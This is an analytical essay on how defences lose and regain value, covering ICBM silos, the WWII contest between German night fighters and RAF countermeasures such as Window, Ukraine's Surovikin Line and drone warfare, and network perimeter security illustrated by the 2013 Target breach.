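One argument for silos is that even if an enemy could destroy them, doing so would take a large share of its warheads. An attacker who wants to be fairly sure of destroying 450 silos needs about 900 warheads, or 58 percent of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side until February 2026. Without the silos, an enemy could attack the main American nuclear bases, two for submarines and three for bombers, with a handful of weapons. James Mattis made this case to senators in 2017, before he became defense secretary, saying that an enemy would have to commit two, three or four weapons to each missile. Both critics and supporters call the silos a "sponge" for enemy warheads.

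Silos force an attacker to use up warheads even when it knows exactly where the silos are. Better accuracy and reliability may reduce the number needed per silo from two to one, but no further if the silos are too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. *The Case for the US ICBM Force* (Kroenig, 2018) reports that by 2018 the United States had missiles in 400 of its 450 silos, and an attacker could hardly risk ignoring the fifty empty ones. Because each Minuteman now carries only one warhead, an attacker aiming two warheads at every silo would use 900 to destroy at most 400.

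Whether the United States gains from this depends on what the enemy would otherwise do with the 900 warheads. If they would have fallen on cities, the silos save lives. But an enemy with enough warheads can attack both, and one that mainly wants to disarm the United States might not fire so many if there were no silos to destroy. To destroy hardened silos, most of the warheads would also have to explode near the ground in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and neighbouring states, and the fallout would drift for hundreds of miles downwind. The Great Plains are much emptier than Korea, but Lieber and Press's simulation of a strike on Korea produced millions of deaths with only ten large warheads.

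## German night air defence and British countermeasures

British bombers attacked German cities at night, German fighters hunted them with radar, and each side kept changing its equipment to counter the other's latest improvement. Missile silos lost much of their protection over decades, but in this contest a defence could lose its value in a single night and regain much of it within a month.

### One fighter to a box

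In July 1940 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told Colonel Josef Kammhuber to build a night-fighter force. Kammhuber's main creation, which the British called the Kammhuber Line, was a belt of radar zones across the bombers' routes. Each zone, or box, was about 20 miles wide. A Freya radar detected approaching aircraft up to 75 miles away but could not measure their height. A more precise Würzburg radar then followed one bomber while a second followed a German fighter. A controller watched both positions on a map table and directed the fighter pilot by radio until he could see the bomber. From February 1942 some fighters also carried their own radar, called Lichtenstein, for the last part of the chase.

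Each station could control only one fighter at a time, as Weapons and Warfare points out. That was enough while British crews chose their own routes and a raid lasted seven hours or more. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, urged Bomber Command to send its aircraft through the middle of a box in one dense column, the "bomber stream".

A rough calculation shows why this worked. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), gives a loaded heavy bomber's outbound speed as about 180 knots, fast enough to cross a 20-mile box in about six minutes. If each interception took that long, a box could manage ten an hour. The defenders would have up to 700 chances to intercept a thousand bombers spread over ten boxes and seven hours, but only 25 if the same thousand flew through one box in 150 minutes. The belt was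 several boxes deep, which multiplies both figures but doesn't change the ratio between them.

Bomber Command first tried the bomber stream over Germany on 30 May 1942, when it sent about a thousand aircraft over Cologne in 150 minutes. Crews could keep together because navigators could use Gee, a new radio aid, to find their rough position. The three waves lost 4.8, 4.1 and 1.9 percent of their aircraft. O'Dell interprets the falling losses as a sign that the defenders were increasingly overwhelmed (*To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*).

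But average losses rose, according to O'Dell, from 3.7 percent between February and May 1942 to around 5 percent from June. Summer nights were clear, more German fighters had radar, and by August the Germans were jamming Gee over occupied Europe. The bomber stream probably kept losses from rising further.

The bomber stream protected only the crews who stayed in it. In June 1943 Bomber Command's Canadian group lost 7.1 percent of its sorties (single flights by one aircraft), while the best British group lost 3.8 percent. Operational researchers noticed that the Canadians flew from the most northerly bases and joined the stream close to the enemy coast, and they suspected that the crews were also straying from it. According to the Government of Canada's official history, later studies put more weight on inexperience, since more than half the crews had flown fewer than ten operations.

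### Why both sides held back the metal strips

Window was the British code name for bundles of metallised paper strips that bomber crews threw out of their aircraft. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects the radar's signal. The Würzburg had a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres filled its screen with false echoes. They also degraded Lichtenstein, which had a wavelength of 61 centimetres.

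The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would affect the radar in fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. German bombers could use it against British night fighters, so the Chiefs withdrew their approval.

Window was supposed to be secret, but it was common gossip in the Royal Air Force and had even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. The head of Fighter Command still worried about its effect on his night fighters, and at a meeting in November Bomber Command's representative did not press for its use. When another meeting recommended Window in April 1943, officials discovered that the factories were making too few strips, and in the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed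 its use again until after the invasion of Sicily.

Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 the British lost 858 bombers, and the Germans lost 27 over Britain. At a meeting on 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still worried about German retaliation. Churchill said he would take responsibility himself, and those present agreed to let Bomber Command use Window from 23 July.

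Germany had its own version of Window, the foil strips that British bombers dropped to confuse radar. When Göring saw the test results in 1942, he was so alarmed that he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures, in case the British heard of them. Britain had also held Window back for fear that the enemy would copy it, but its engineers had been modifying their own radars. The fear did more harm in Germany because it left the defenders without a countermeasure.

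Britain delayed using Window for sixteen months. The Chiefs of Staff estimated that Window would have saved 286 bombers and their crews, a third of the losses, if Bomber Command had used it from April 1943. Their estimate assumes that the Germans would have been slow to adapt, but in fact they adapted quickly. Kammhuber said after the war that the British had chosen exactly the right time. According to Weapons and Warfare, he believed that German industry could have produced large numbers of resistant radars if Window had come earlier, but had almost no spare capacity by July 1943. Kammhuber lost his command after Window defeated his system, so he had a motive for blaming the factories. But he had a point about the timing, because by July 1943 Bomber Command also had eleven times as many four-engined bombers as in January 1942 and could do far more with a short advantage.

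### Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943 Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, each with orders to drop a bundle of Window every minute. The strips produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 bombers. German controllers could not direct their fighters, and searchlights swung aimlessly. Three more raids followed in the next nine nights. Webster and Frankland give the losses.

| Raids | Bombers lost |
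|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window | 6.1% |
| Main raids of the Ruhr campaign, March–July 1943 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0% |
| Main raids on Germany, 24 July–18 November 1943 | 4.1% |

At the loss rate of earlier Hamburg raids, the British would have lost about 48 aircraft in the first raid instead of 12. They used the brief respite from heavy losses to return to the same city, which normally raised losses because the defenders gathered there. By the Canadian history's count, Bomber Command killed about 45,000 people in July, most of them in Hamburg.

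Losses rose with every raid. Violent thunderstorms probably added to the losses on 2 August, but the Germans had begun to adapt by the second raid. Over the next four months the loss rate was only about an eighth lower than in the Ruhr campaign. Window helped more than this comparison suggests, because many of the later raids went deeper into Germany and gave German fighters more time to attack.

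### Out of the boxes

By 27 July German controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber. Instead they broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots found their own targets. Window hid the individual bombers, but the cloud of strips still showed roughly where the stream was.

The Germans also sent single-engined day fighters to circle over the target, a method they called Wild Boar. The pilots looked for bombers against the fires and searchlights, so they needed no radar. Twin-engined crews joined them over Berlin in August. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers this way. The crew still disliked the method because they were used to working alone. It was also dangerous in bad weather, because the day fighters had no equipment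 for landing blind and pilots who could not find a gap in the clouds had to bail out.

A more lasting method, Tame Boar, sent twin-engined fighters to join the stream and attack it along its whole route. The Germans first used it in strength on 17 August 1943, when the British bombed the rocket research station at Peenemünde, and it helped inflict losses of 7 percent. On 31 August they shot down 47 of the 622 aircraft sent to Berlin. The Kammhuber Line had tied each fighter to its own box, so most fighters had nothing to do while the stream passed through a few boxes. Window wrecked that system and led the Germans to use their fighters as a mobile reserve, which within weeks was doing more damage than the boxes had.

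The British next attacked the commentary. Bombers broadcast the noise of their own engines on German frequencies, and German speakers in England gave pilots false orders. On 17 November false orders made most of the night fighters land, and only one bomber failed to return from Ludwigshafen. The Germans answered with stronger transmitters. When speech could not get through, they used music from a forces radio station to indicate a city, such as waltzes for Munich and jazz for Berlin, but the British jammed the music too.

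The British also sent small groups of fast Mosquito bombers to imitate large raids. On 7 October, Mosquitoes drew the German fighters to Munich while the main force bombed Stuttgart and lost 1.2 percent of its aircraft. Such tricks depended on fooling a single controller and failed badly when he guessed right.

Meanwhile the Germans fitted their night fighters with a new radar, the SN-2, which worked on a frequency that the existing strips did not affect. Most of the fighters had it by early 1944. The Germans also learned to home in on the bombers' own radar signals. One receiver, Naxos, picked up H2S, the radar that British navigators used to see the ground. Another, Flensburg, picked up Monica, a tail radar meant to warn the crew of fighters.

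The loss rate in raids on Berlin rose from 4.0 percent in November 1943 to 4.8 in December and 6.1 in January. RAF studies had concluded that losses of 5 percent over three months would make a bomber force unacceptably weak. At that rate only about one crew in five would survive a standard tour of thirty operations. On 19 February 1944 the British lost 78 aircraft on a raid to Leipzig, 9.5 percent of those sent. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, largely broke off the attack on Berlin and sent his crews by more southerly routes.

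### Nuremberg

On the night of 30 March 1944 Bomber Command sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 95 of them, or 11.9 percent, its worst loss of the war. The route ran almost straight for nearly 250 miles, from Charleroi in Belgium to Fulda in Germany, and passed close to two radio beacons where German fighters assembled. There was a half moon. The planners had counted on cloud to hide the bombers, but they did not cancel the raid when a reconnaissance crew reported that cloud was unlikely. The bombers also left white condensation trails at a height where they seldom formed.

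The German controller ignored the diversions and gathered his fighters at the two beacons. According to 115squadron-raf.be's *30/31 March 1944*, which quotes Bomber Command's campaign diary, 82 of the bombers went down on the way to the target or near it. Most of the German fighters then had to land, so there was less fighting on the flight home.

The official historians, Webster and Frankland, blame the losses on unusually bad luck and uncharacteristically poor planning, so the figure of 11.9 percent exaggerates the strength of the German defence. Four nights earlier Bomber Command had lost only nine of 705 aircraft over Essen. But losses had been climbing since November on much better planned raids, and Webster and Frankland conclude that the night fighters had by then gained the advantage in the skies over Germany.

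### How the Germans lost the advantage again

Bomber Command first got relief when the Allies were preparing to invade France and it shifted most of its effort to French railways and other targets close to Britain. In March its heavy bombers had flown 1,947 sorties against France and lost eight aircraft. The Germans soon moved fighters west, but the bombers now spent much less time within their reach.

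On 13 July 1944 an inexperienced German crew lost its way and landed a Junkers 88 night fighter in Suffolk. The aircraft carried the SN-2 and Flensburg, neither of which British intelligence had known about. The British already had longer strips, made to deceive coastal radars on D-Day, which worked against the SN-2, and bomber crews were dropping them within days. Trials with the captured aircraft showed that Flensburg could detect Monica from up to 130 miles away, so Harris had Monica removed from every bomber.

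The heavy aircraft of a specialist British force, 100 Group, jammed German radars and radios and dropped strips to imitate raids. Its Mosquito fighters hunted German night fighters by homing in on their radar. Some German pilots flew as low as 100 feet in the dark to avoid the Mosquitos. Between August 1944 and January 1945, Bomber Command lost only 1.3 percent of its aircraft on the principal night raids.

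O'Dell argues that electronic warfare was the main reason German night air defence declined. Other common explanations are that the Allied armies overran the German radar stations in France and Belgium, and that Germany ran out of fuel to fly and to train new crews. O'Dell's best evidence comes from June 1945, when the RAF flew eleven mock raids against the intact German radar network in Denmark, with experienced German operators at the controls. The operators never managed to tell a decoy from a real raid. These trials show that jamming alone could deny ground controllers a reliable picture of a raid. But they took place in daylight and no night fighters flew, so they cannot show how much fuel and training mattered in the air. German night fighters could still inflict heavy losses in favourable conditions. The Government of Canada's *Armageddon over Germany* compares the force to an old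 boxer who can still land hard blows, and on a clear night in March 1945 it shot down 8.7 percent of the Lancasters sent to Nuremberg.

### What set the pace

The table shows how long each advantage lasted, from its first regular use to the first effective countermeasure. The dates are approximate because new equipment reached squadrons gradually.

| Advantage | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gee, March 1942 | German jamming, August 1942 | 5 months |
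| Lichtenstein radar, February 1942 | Window, July 1943 | 17 months |
| Oboe, a precise British bombing aid, December 1942 | German jamming, January 1944 | 13 months |
| H2S, January 1943 | Naxos, November 1943 | 10 months |
| Window, July 1943 | Free-ranging fighters, August 1943 | 3–4 weeks |
| SN-2 radar, early 1944 | Longer strips, July 1944 | about 6 months |

Captured equipment prompted several of these changes, but each side could respond quickly only if it already had the means. The Germans jammed Oboe within a week of recovering a set from a Mosquito, and the British introduced longer Window strips just as quickly. The Germans took much longer to counter H2S. They found a set in a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam early in 1943, but they had barely begun their own research on such short wavelengths and needed most of the year to develop a receiver and get it into fighters. They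 countered Window fastest because this needed hardly any new equipment, only a different way of using pilots and radios.

Oboe also shows the value of preparing the next step in advance. The British had expected the jamming and switched to new wavelengths as soon as it began. They kept the old signal on the air as a decoy, and the Germans went on jamming it for more than six months.

Training and production determined which side could survive months when the other was ahead. Between January 1943 and March 1944, the number of crewed bombers Bomber Command could send out rose from 515 to 974, despite its losses. The German night-fighter force gained only 67 crews in the year after March 1943, ending with 376. Bomber Command could therefore keep growing even while it was losing in the winter of 1943–44, whereas the Germans had few experienced crews to spare.

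Lichtenstein's seventeen months is the longest entry in the table because the British feared that the Germans would copy the countermeasure. For most of that time the British could have blinded the radar by dropping strips, but chose not to. The retaliation they feared never amounted to much, because by the time both sides were dropping strips, the German bomber force was too weak to exploit them.

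## The Surovikin Line and fortification under drones

Russian troops built the Surovikin Line across southern Ukraine in the winter of 2022–23. The following summer it stopped a Ukrainian offensive that Western governments had helped plan and equip. Since then drones have changed the fighting so much that a large open trench can be one of the most dangerous places on the front.

### Three lines and their minefields

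Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in September 2022, and in November the Russians withdrew from the city of Kherson. General Sergei Surovikin, the Russian commander in Ukraine, responded by ordering defence lines across the occupied territories. *Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a field report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, says he lost his command in January 2023 partly because he was preparing defences when the Kremlin wanted to attack. His successor's winter offensive failed, and the army fell back on the lines Surovikin had begun.

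The Russians concentrated their defences on the road from Orikhiv through Tokmak to Melitopol, because an army that reached Melitopol could cut the land route from Russia to Crimea. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024) describes three successive lines with a total depth of about 30 kilometres. The first was a "disruption" belt of lightly manned positions that the defenders could give up and then counterattack. Behind it were the main line and then a reserve line. Ditches and rows of concrete pyramids called dragon's teeth blocked vehicles, while infantry held trenches, many of them along the tree lines between fields.

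Two Russian regiments held each ten kilometres of front, with others in the second line. In total, the Russians could bring 105,000 troops, about 470 tanks, more than 720 guns and some 60 combat helicopters to the sector.

Russian doctrine called for minefields 120 metres deep. Ukrainian engineers could get infantry across one with a line charge, a rocket that pulls a hose full of explosive over the mines, where the hose explodes and clears a lane. After the first battles the Russians tried to make the fields up to 500 metres deep, too deep for any quick breach. But their brigades received only enough mines for the standard depth, and spreading these over 500 metres cut the density to about a quarter. They filled the gaps with improvised explosives and often stacked two anti-tank mines together. A tank with a dozer blade had often survived three single mines before the fourth stopped it,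 but a double mine stopped it at once. The new fields were less regular and no longer matched the Russians' own maps, which made them harder to scout.

### Five possible routes

Ukraine's general staff considered five routes of attack. Its troops would have had the most room to manoeuvre around Bakhmut in the east, but there was little worth capturing there. Crossing the Dnipro river would have bypassed much of the line, but the Russians could have attacked the crossing points and cut off supplies. A route along a ridge beside the river would have avoided the densest defences, but the troops would have had to cross two rivers, with the Dnipro at their backs and a nuclear power station nearby. The last two routes ran south through defences of similar strength, and the one through Tokmak was shorter.

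The Ukrainians attacked toward Tokmak, where the line was strongest, because every way around the line looked worse. The Russians had studied the same ground and reached the same conclusion. Leaked American documents and months of public talk about a spring offensive confirmed it.

The original plan was for twelve brigades to attack on a 30-kilometre front and isolate Tokmak within seven days. At that speed they would meet only six regiments, about 30 percent of the available Russian troops, before the rest could arrive. Watling and colleagues think this plan was sound, but the army that carried it out was much weaker than the plan assumed. Most of the new brigades consisted of recruits with about five weeks of basic training and perhaps a month of training together. Some brigades had up to five types of armoured vehicle, usually without manuals or spare parts.

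### How the breaches failed

To breach a minefield, attackers first shell the defenders and blind them with smoke, then clear lanes and send armour through quickly. On the Tokmak road, the assault on 4 June began after sunrise, about three hours after the first bombardment, and the attackers' gunners had no smoke shells. The leading corps had ten mine-clearing vehicles, which overheated after long ploughing, and the Russians aimed their anti-tank missiles at them first. Usually only the first vehicle in a column could clear mines. When it stopped, the vehicles behind could not turn round or pass it without leaving the lane and hitting mines. Russian artillery then shelled the stranded column.

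Watling and Reynolds describe one such attack at Novodarivka, a ruined village farther east that a single Russian company held. On 4 June engineers blasted two lanes through the minefield, each six metres wide. In the eastern lane two tanks led a column of armoured trucks, which bogged down in the churned ground. Two hidden Russian tanks then drove out and destroyed the vehicles one after another. A second company tried the western lane, met two more tanks, sped up and strayed off the cleared strip, where mines stopped every vehicle. The attackers lost two companies' worth of vehicles, but enough infantry reached the village on foot to begin clearing it, which took another week.

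The next attack, near the village of Rivnopil, went far better. Two tanks fired from the front while artillery laid smoke, as if to cover an advance. A platoon then opened fire from the east, and the Russians shifted to face it. Another platoon, which had crept up on the west side, stormed the thinned-out trenches, and the defenders fled. Losses were light, but the Ukrainians took two weeks to capture the two villages, advancing 700 to 1,200 metres every three to five days.

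### The road to Robotyne

On the Tokmak road, too, the Ukrainians turned to small attacks on foot. These began to work. In one case fifteen men drove 88 Russians from a position. But the Russians had prepared for the loss of trenches. At first they shelled the trenches once the Ukrainians were inside. Later they rigged some with explosives, withdrew through the back and blew them up. They also counterattacked at night with infantry and armour.

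Ukrainian forces then had to bring food and ammunition to every position, and evacuate the wounded, through a few narrow lanes that the Russians could watch with drones. Russian artillery scattered new mines over lanes that engineers had already cleared. Ka-52 helicopters fired missiles from eight to ten kilometres away, beyond the range of most of Ukraine's air defences at the front. War games before the offensive had identified both helicopters and mines as serious dangers. But the United States did not supply missiles that could hit the helicopters at their bases until October, and Ukraine's partners were still sending mine-clearing vehicles in August.

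Lancet drones kept Ukrainian guns from moving forward behind the infantry. These drones circle until their operators find a target, then dive into it. Russian jamming also made some of the best Western ammunition far less accurate. About 70 percent of Excalibur guided shells hit their targets early in the war, but by August 2023 only 6 percent did.

In July Ukraine committed the troops it had been saving to exploit a breakthrough, and narrowed the attack from 30 kilometres to ten. The Russians no longer had to worry about an attack elsewhere and could replace tired regiments with fresh ones. When the Ukrainians raised their flag in Robotyne in late August, they were still more than 20 kilometres from Tokmak, in a corridor seven kilometres wide with Russians on the high ground on both sides. By mid-September commanders knew they would not reach Tokmak. The plan had required an advance of more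 than four kilometres a day. *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the average advance in the south at 90 metres a day at the height of the offensive.

### Fortifications or mistakes?

Euromaidan Press reports that the allies blamed each other. The American military, which had helped with the planning, said Ukraine had spread its forces over three fronts instead of concentrating them in the south. Ukrainian officials said Ukraine had received too few weapons, too late.

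Stephen Biddle's *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* puts more weight on the defences, arguing that attackers have struggled against deep, prepared positions for over a century. They usually break through only when the defenders are thinly spread, too far forward, badly supplied or unwilling to fight. In his view this was true of the Russians in 2022 but not in 2023. According to SIWPS's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, a summary from an institute at Columbia University, where he teaches, he considers this the best explanation for the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

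Watling and colleagues blame Ukraine's preparations more than the Russian line. They think the twelve brigades could have broken through to Tokmak if fully equipped and fast enough. Instead, experienced troops held other parts of the front while inexperienced ones led the main attack. When the planners realised they lacked the forces for the original plan, they hoped the shock of the assault would make the Russians run, as they had near Kharkiv. But the Russians had collapsed there mainly because they had too few men. Watling and colleagues wrote their report with the Ukrainian general staff and say it is not impartial, though most of these criticisms are of Ukraine.

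Comparing 2022 with 2023 doesn't show how much the fortifications mattered, because Russia's force in Ukraine also grew from about 200,000 to 420,000. Kherson offers a better test. In 2022, before the mobilisation, the Russians had three defence lines around the city, held by some of their best troops. Ukrainian ground attacks slowed there too, and the Russians withdrew, in good order, only because Ukraine could hit the river crossings that supplied them. This supports Biddle, since the defences held up against a more experienced Ukrainian force.

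Rivnopil also supports Biddle's explanation. Better tactics greatly reduced the losses, so training mattered. But even skilful attacks were slow, and the Russians mainly needed time to bring up the other 70 percent of their troops. A stronger Ukrainian army would have got farther than Robotyne, but it seems less likely that it would have covered 30 kilometres in a week against an enemy who knew where it was coming. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits the Russians with combining fixed positions and manoeuvre, and most of the worst Ukrainian losses did come when tanks, helicopters or artillery caught vehicles already stuck among mines.

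### Kursk

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border into the Kursk region, where Russia had few soldiers, and took the Russians almost completely by surprise. Russia had dug trenches and set out concrete obstacles there, but the defenders were mostly border guards and young conscripts. Within three weeks Ukraine held nearly 1,300 square kilometres by its own count, including the town of Sudzha, and had taken hundreds of prisoners whom it could exchange for captured Ukrainians.

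Ukraine also hoped that Russia would pull troops away from its attack on Pokrovsk, a town in eastern Ukraine. Russia mostly drew troops from elsewhere, later including more than 10,000 North Koreans, and kept advancing on Pokrovsk. The Ukrainians in Kursk depended largely on one road from the border. Early in 2025 Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, began hunting their supply vehicles along it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) says Rubikon developed its methods of attacking supplies in this campaign. Russia retook Sudzha in March and announced in April that it had retaken the whole region, although Ukraine denied this.

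The attack gained far more ground in three weeks than the 2023 offensive had in four months. Holding that ground was much harder and occupied some of Ukraine's best brigades for more than half a year. The sector was weak partly because Russia could tolerate losing land there for a while.

### What drones did to the trench

Both sides in Ukraine now have so many drones that any vehicle or group of soldiers near the front is likely to come under attack. This makes the argument in Biddle (2023), *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, that new weapons had changed the war only gradually, less convincing than it was, though it was fair in a summer when mines and artillery did much of the damage. Soldiers call the area under threat from drones the kill zone. It has no agreed boundary, and the danger fades gradually with distance. The Institute for the Study of War put it at 15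 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May 2026, while the Hoover Institution gives a depth of 20 to 50 kilometres. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, describes a band 10 to 20 miles wide along a front of more than 700 miles.

Édouard Maurin, who fought as a volunteer on the Ukrainian side, saw two kinds of position tested a few hundred metres apart near Pokrovsk in January 2025. One was an open trench system 80 metres long and 30 metres wide, with bunkers and firing slits. The Russians knew exactly where it was. The first eight men his platoon sent there were dead, wounded or otherwise out of action within a day, and the next four within ten minutes. The other position was two holes under the trees, with three riflemen in each. A drone brought them ammunition and water, and they held for ten days against the same assault. Maurin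 concludes in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (2026) that any position the enemy can know in advance is now a major liability.

This is one man's account of one fight, and the two positions differed in size and cover as well as in secrecy. But his account fits what has happened along the whole front. Soldiers have moved into small camouflaged holes, cellars and tunnels. Maurin still thinks a trench is useful as the entrance to something deeper, although a glide bomb can hit the entrance. Ukrainian troops hang netting over supply roads to catch drones. Both armies use drones to drop mines on roads and paths, so a route that was safe in the evening may be mined by morning.

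Drones also let a few soldiers hold a long front, an extreme form of economy of force. The title of Hvylya's interview with the military analyst Michael Kofman, *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, gives a figure for how thinly the front is held. If those fifteen were in groups of three, the groups would be about 200 metres apart.

### Through the gaps

Attackers go through these gaps. Since 2025 Russia has mainly sent in one to three infantrymen at a time, using trees, ruins and pipes for cover. They slip past the Ukrainian positions and meet at an agreed point behind them. When enough have gathered, often about a squad, they help to attack a strongpoint. The two sides' positions end up mixed together, with no continuous line between them. *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026) reported on 30 November that Russian groups of two to four were still trying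 this.

Russia is using infiltration, an old way past a fixed defence, on a very small scale, and its advance is slow. A few men on foot can get through the kill zone, but tanks and supply trucks cannot easily follow them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia gained an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025, or about 4,800 over the year, which is less than one percent of Ukraine. In the first four months of 2026 the rate fell to 2.9 square kilometres a day, not counting areas where Russian infiltrators were present but not in control.

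Attackers who want to advance faster have to deal with the drone crews first. In spring 2026 the Ukrainians struck Russian air defences and supply roads, some more than 100 kilometres behind the front. In March, Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions in one southern sector. The institute thought the war might be entering a new phase with more movement.

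By November this had not happened on any large scale. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive north of Sloviansk whose preparations began in May. The Ukrainians first cut off supplies to the Russian drone and jamming units. Small groups then infiltrated, and the army advanced 10 to 15 kilometres. The soldiers credit a new tactic that they will not describe, but Meduza finds nothing in the published videos that differs from earlier offensives. The Russian drone crews had become the most important part of the defence, and although they were mobile and could hide, they needed supplies just as a fortress garrison does.

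### The new lines in Poland and the Baltic states

In 2024, Poland began East Shield, a programme to fortify its borders with Belarus and Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic coast. ta3's *Na hranici s Ruskom rastie obranný val NATO* (2026), a Slovak television report, shows thousands of concrete anti-tank obstacles on the Kaliningrad border, along with trenches, barbed wire and ground prepared for minefields. German army engineers are helping to dig anti-tank ditches.

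Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed in January 2024 to build a joint Baltic Defence Line. Estonia plans to build about 600 small bunkers, each for roughly ten soldiers. The three countries are storing many of their obstacles near the border so they can put them out in a crisis. They have also left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, as Poland and Finland have.

The ditches, concrete and mines follow the example of the Surovikin Line, and the small bunkers suit a battlefield full of drones better than a large fort would. Poland's plans also include sensors and defences against drones. But satellites can photograph anything these countries build in peacetime. This matters more for a bunker with people inside than for a ditch, which still stops a tank even when the enemy knows where it is. Maurin's experience suggests using such bunkers as shelters or decoys and fighting from places chosen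 later. Storing the obstacles also helps, because an attacker cannot be sure where they will go, but somebody then has to decide in time to put them out.

Both programmes also depend on warning and on troops to cover the obstacles, and both are far from finished. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Военных немецкой армии задействовали на границе Польши с Беларусью и Россией* (2026), citing the Polish defence ministry, says Poland expects to finish East Shield by 2028 and that its borders with Belarus and Russia total about 600 kilometres. In July 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Поляки будують "Східний щит" зі швидкістю равлика* reported that East Shield covered 61 kilometres. Forests, rivers and marshes protect some of the remaining 540 kilometres, but an attacker could choose where to cross the rest.

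## Network perimeters and attackers already inside

In the 1990s companies came to defend their computer networks much as rulers had once defended towns, with one strong barrier at the edge. The barrier was a firewall, a device that stands between a company's network and the internet and lets through only certain kinds of traffic. Security engineers call this the perimeter model. People and machines inside the firewall count as trusted and everything outside as dangerous, so an intruder who gets in meets few further checks.

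### What the firewall stops

Engineers doubted the perimeter model from the start. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had set up an early gateway for AT&T, called it "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre" (Spencer and Pizio, 2023, *The de-perimeterisation of information security*). Four years later, engineers at an Internet Architecture Board workshop worried that firewalls encouraged lax security behind them. But they understood why companies bought them. A company might own tens of thousands of machines running different software, and guarding one gateway was far less work than securing them all. In a kind of economy of force, companies defended the inside lightly so that their experts could concentrate on the edge.

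Firewalls still keep out many attackers. Paul Simmonds, who ran information security at several large companies, compared them in 2004 to a sieve that holds back the lumps, meaning amateurs with ready-made tools and floods of junk traffic. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agree that firewalls help against attackers on the internet, but consider them much less useful against someone already inside and no help in protecting employees who work from home or data stored with a cloud company.

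### From foothold to goal

An intruder first needs a foothold, usually on an unimportant computer. An employee may open an infected attachment, or an internet-facing machine, sometimes the firewall itself, may have a software flaw. The security company Sophos could identify the exact flaw in 52 of its recent cases, and more than two-thirds of those involved a single flaw in SonicWall firewalls (Sophos, *Nowhere, man*, 2026). Where the flaw was known, the attack typically came 322 days after the maker had published a fix or warning. The most capable attackers don't wait for a fix or warning, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers on average begin exploiting a flaw a week before a fix exists.

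From the foothold, the intruder looks for credentials, the passwords and digital keys that prove who a user is. A stolen password may open a second computer, which may hold the password to a third. Moving from machine to machine in this way is called lateral movement, and software can work out the best path to whatever the intruder came for, such as customer records, designs or backups.

The firewall at the network's edge can rarely stop an intruder from moving between inside machines, because that traffic normally doesn't cross it. Other tools may also miss the intruder. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that 82 percent of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malicious software. In those cases, the intruders used valid accounts and approved connections.

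### Target, 2013

The American retailer Target had firewalls, intrusion-detection software and a recent certificate of compliance with the card industry's security rules. In 2013, thieves still stole 40 million payment card records and the contact details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press and expert accounts.

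| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Target gets its certificate; by about this time the thieves have a supplier's password |
| 12 November | The thieves enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They try out their software on a few tills |
| 30 November | Their software is on most tills; they install more to send the data out, and alarms go off |
| 2 December | Data begins to leave, and more alarms go off |
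| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |
| 19 December | Target announces the theft of the card records |
| 10 January 2014 | Target announces the theft of the contact details |

The supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. The thieves apparently stole its password with an infected email. Fazio used a free security program that did not check files as they arrived, and Target seldom asked small contractors for a second proof of identity. Public accounts did not establish how the thieves got from the billing system to the tills, though they may have used a default account that came with a management program.

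The perimeter probably forced the thieves to go through a contractor, and it gave Target time. Twenty days passed between the break-in and the first data leaving the network. But the security staff did not react to the alarms, and had not allowed the detection software to delete what it found. The alarms may have gone off so often that the staff took them for mistakes. The detection system was in place but nobody was ready to act, as with the minefield in Tunisia that no American weapon covered.

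The committee's staff analysed the case using the "kill chain", a model that researchers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, from studying the victim to the final theft or damage. An attacker has to complete all seven, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. Target detected the attack at two of the later stages but still lost the data.

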